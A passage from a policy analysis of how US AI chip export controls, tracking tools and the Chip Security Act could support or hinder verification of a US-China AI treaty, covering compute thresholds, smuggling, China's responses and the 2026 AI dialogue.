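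Baker and colleagues suggest open designs for the security parts of a chip, and methods for comparing a manufactured chip with its published design. Harack and colleagues prefer to move the sensitive functions into devices simple enough for both sides to inspect. Their approach seems more promising for a treaty between rivals, because neither government would have to trust the other's most complicated product. It also means that much of the trusted hardware would come from a separate programme. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

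Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It doesn't cover Chinese processors at all. An agreement that checked only recent American chips would leave China's own production unmonitored. Network taps and power sensors could help because inspectors can add them to existing machines of any make. If an older chip still can't be verified, the parties could replace it or keep it switched off under observation, at some cost to its owner. Older chips will also matter less as companies retire them.

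Of the export enforcement tools, operating licences are the least suited to an international agreement. The United States could use them to shut down smuggled chips, but under an agreement China would have to let a rival turn off part of its economy. International nuclear inspectors cannot shut down reactors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through the chips, and other researchers have proposed requiring consent from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments.

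Sharing the switch makes it fairer but doesn't settle who should control it. If every government must agree to a shutdown, the accused state can block it, and if any one government can order a shutdown, each can shut the others down. A majority vote avoids both problems but needs members besides the United States and China, and those two would have to agree on who the others are. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer for what happens when a government fails to respond. An AI treaty with good verification could also do without the switch and let each side withdraw if the other cheated, as the Cold War missile treaties did.

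### How falling compute needs weaken the rules

Rules based on compute depend on dangerous models needing a lot of it, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

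The change matters most for finding hidden data centres. Suppose a chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second, roughly like an H100, and averages 40 percent of that over a 100-day training run. A run of 10^26 operations then needs about 29,000 chips. Two years later, about 800 chips could achieve the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can mostly find facilities with at least 10,000 H100-class chips if nobody is trying to hide them, but warn that this figure comes from a single analysis. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. The training run in the example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about seven months.

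Training across several sites adds to the problem. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training.

One reply is that a treaty could concentrate on the most advanced models, which would still need more compute than anyone could easily hide. Evidence from 2026 weakens that reply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit only training runs above 10^27 operations,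 so they would not have stopped those models. The strictest would prohibit runs above 10^24. At a sixfold yearly gain, algorithmic progress would cover the gap between those two limits in less than four years.

Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller facilities. They could also add tests of what finished models can do, or restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which would be far harder to check than a count of chips. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if a single training run becomes small, a company may still need many chips for the experiments that lead to the next improvement. A treaty could therefore limit the total number of chips a developer holds as well as the size of its largest run. Export enforcement tools would suit such a limit because they are better at counting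 and locating chips than at showing what the chips compute.

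## The record since 2022: enforcement, the Chip Security Act and China's response

The United States began restricting AI chips on 7 October 2022. The first rule applied to chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on two of its best chips to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600, and kept selling them to China. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and relying mainly on a performance score, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, that scores just under 2,400.

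President Biden's last major rule, in January 2025, extended licensing to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. It had stopped H20 sales to China in April but let them resume in August in exchange for a share of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has the same performance score as the H100, more than three times the 2023 threshold. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later Washington still allows H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making the chip. The company still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

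Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

The United States has shown that it will bargain over its chip export controls, but each time it relaxes them in exchange for money or minerals, it has less left to offer for an AI agreement.

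### The Chip Security Act

On 15 May 2025, two days after the administration announced the end of the Biden rule, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill to track exported chips. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a much longer version to add to the annual defence bill, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

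| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What meets it | Location verification | On-site audits, statements by an approved company, a timed location check, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Licence holders must make them | Commerce may require them |
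| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Study of ways to verify what a chip is computing | Required | Not listed |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

Most of the loosening came early. A proposed replacement text from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already allowed a year and accepted audits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute on 26 March 2026. The bill record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

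The June amendment is weaker than the committee's March text in at least two places. The March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule that included a duty to report suspected diversion. The June amendment requires the mechanisms "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations, and the final rule "may include" the reporting duty. The amendment also lets Commerce waive any requirement it finds unduly burdensome for American competitiveness, if the department gives Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

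None of the texts from May 2025, July 2025 or June 2026 mentions an international agreement on AI. The original bill's stated aims are to make American technology the foundation of AI worldwide, protect exported chips from diversion, and improve compliance with export law. It also includes the hope that better detection of smuggling will allow looser controls and larger shipments to partner countries, which is close to Burga's case for conditional controls. The clause closest to a treaty provision directs Commerce to study further mechanisms that could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective". The June amendment omits that purpose from its equivalent list.

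In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast, the chairman, presents the bill as a way to win the "AI Arms Race", and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praises it for denying adversaries computing power. FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, likewise urged members to support it as national security legislation in its *Action Alert* (2026). Rehman supports the bill for a different reason, which is that the record of chips could later help to verify a treaty to pause AI development. Rehman favours such a treaty and wants the bill changed to require Commerce to keep the record. This is the infrastructure argument in its plainest form, but it comes from a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise.

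The chip industry's trade association opposed the bill, and Rehman assumes that its pressure lengthened the deadlines. Several clauses in the June amendment address objections that chip companies have made or could be expected to make. Under these clauses, the bill would not instruct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity.

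The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the final text was still to come. On 7 December Scott said he was confident that the measures could pass that month (EconoTimes, *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China*, 2026). The final wording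 could still differ from Huizenga's amendment.

### Smuggling, audits and tracking

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because officials lose track of chips after export. Treaty inspectors starting today would face the same problem.

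Prosecutions show how smugglers work but not how many there are. In March 2026, a week before the House committee voted, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. It also reports charges against two Americans and a Chinese national over a plot to send China 600 restricted chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip, so the number of processors may have been several times higher.

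Dummy servers like these could fool a Chip Security Act auditor who counts machines and reads their labels. A timed location check would be harder to fool because the chip itself has to respond. The June amendment would let Commerce accept either method. Rehman adds that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give a data centre time to hide evidence before a visit, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. Audits could still help prepare for a treaty if Commerce made some of them at short notice, because they would train people to inspect foreign data centres and get companies used to letting inspectors in, which a remote check does not do.

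In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version of the bill to add only the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Companies would presumably do much of the checking itself, and a rival government would have little reason to accept their word.

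Most of the tracking that exists so far is Nvidia's. Three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about export controls, the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. No statute yet requires the software, but Congress was close to passing one and lawmakers were pressing the company over smuggling. This is the best evidence in the record for the infrastructure claim, because export enforcement has pushed the largest chip designer to deploy a tool that a treaty could also use. With no treaty in prospect, it is hard to see what else would have done so.

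The tool would cover only part of what a treaty needs, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't fill the largest gaps. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. China would be unlikely to accept inspections of its data centres unless it could inspect American ones, so a treaty would need records and mechanisms that the Act leaves out. The amendment would cover H200s licensed for sale in China. Those sales could have shown whether American checks work on chips in Chinese hands, but they have stopped. The amendment also no longer lists research into verifying what chips compute.

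If the bill became law in December 2026 on the June terms, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027 and the assessment of stronger ones a year later. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, or decide not to. That could delay them until December 2030, little more than a year before chipmaking may start to become less concentrated, by Ansari's estimate.

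### How much leverage the controls have produced

China has far less computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites and doesn't measure the national gap, but it fits Epoch's explanation that China has plenty of energy while Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and less efficient ones.

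The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best models on public sale. Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Access to chips in foreign data centres may partly explain why the gap is so small. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such chips entirely. If that is right, and if BIS can enforce the November rule, the rule could give Washington more leverage than the earlier controls did.

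This evidence does not isolate the effect of the controls. No one can observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy chips after 2022, and over the same years Chinese companies improved their algorithms, American companies spent heavily on data centres, and the US government changed the rules several times. A three-month lag could mean that the controls have barely worked, or that without them China would be level or ahead. The compute gap is better evidence of an effect, because the controls act on chips directly, but Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia even without the controls.

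China's behaviour suggests that the controls hurt, but it has responded with export controls of its own. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its rules on chipmaking tools and advanced memory, China banned the export of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and weapons. By the time of the truce over rare earths in October 2025, both countries were using their controls as leverage to get the other's removed.

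China has also objected to tracking. On 31 July 2025, eleven weeks after Huizenga introduced the bill, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. In July 2026, after reports that the Senate would put three chip bills into the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These responses don't rule out mutual tracking under a treaty, but they suggest that China now associates the technology with American surveillance and containment. That could make it harder for negotiators to present the same tools as neutral.

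### The talks of 2026

The controls did not stop the American and Chinese governments from talking about AI. On 20 September 2026, days before a summit in Washington, their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns at talks in New York, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the agreement in nearly the same words, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

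The agreement requires very little. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Those questions were still open on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date for the next round. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither. Pre-release checks would be a natural subject for verification, but neither government had proposed a way to verify them.

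Chips do not appear in the published terms of the AI dialogue. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists only the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House also announced trade deals, under which China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal and both countries would lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments may have discussed chips in private, and China may have agreed to talk partly because it is short of them. But an incident channel benefits both sides whatever their relative strength, so China's agreement to one is little evidence of whether leverage could win limits on AI. Neither government has publicly offered to trade chip controls for such limits, and nobody has yet tried to negotiate an AI treaty on that basis.

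The defence bill would make such an offer harder. Besides the Chip Security Act, it is set to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The administration already bans the most advanced sales, so the main change would be that a president could no longer lift the ban alone. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a survey in which 57 percent of Americans favoured strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent opposed them. A law could help American negotiators by making the threat to withhold chips more believable, but it would also make a promise to supply them less believable. Until about June 2028, Washington could not deliver Blackwell chips under a deal unless Congress first changed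 the law.
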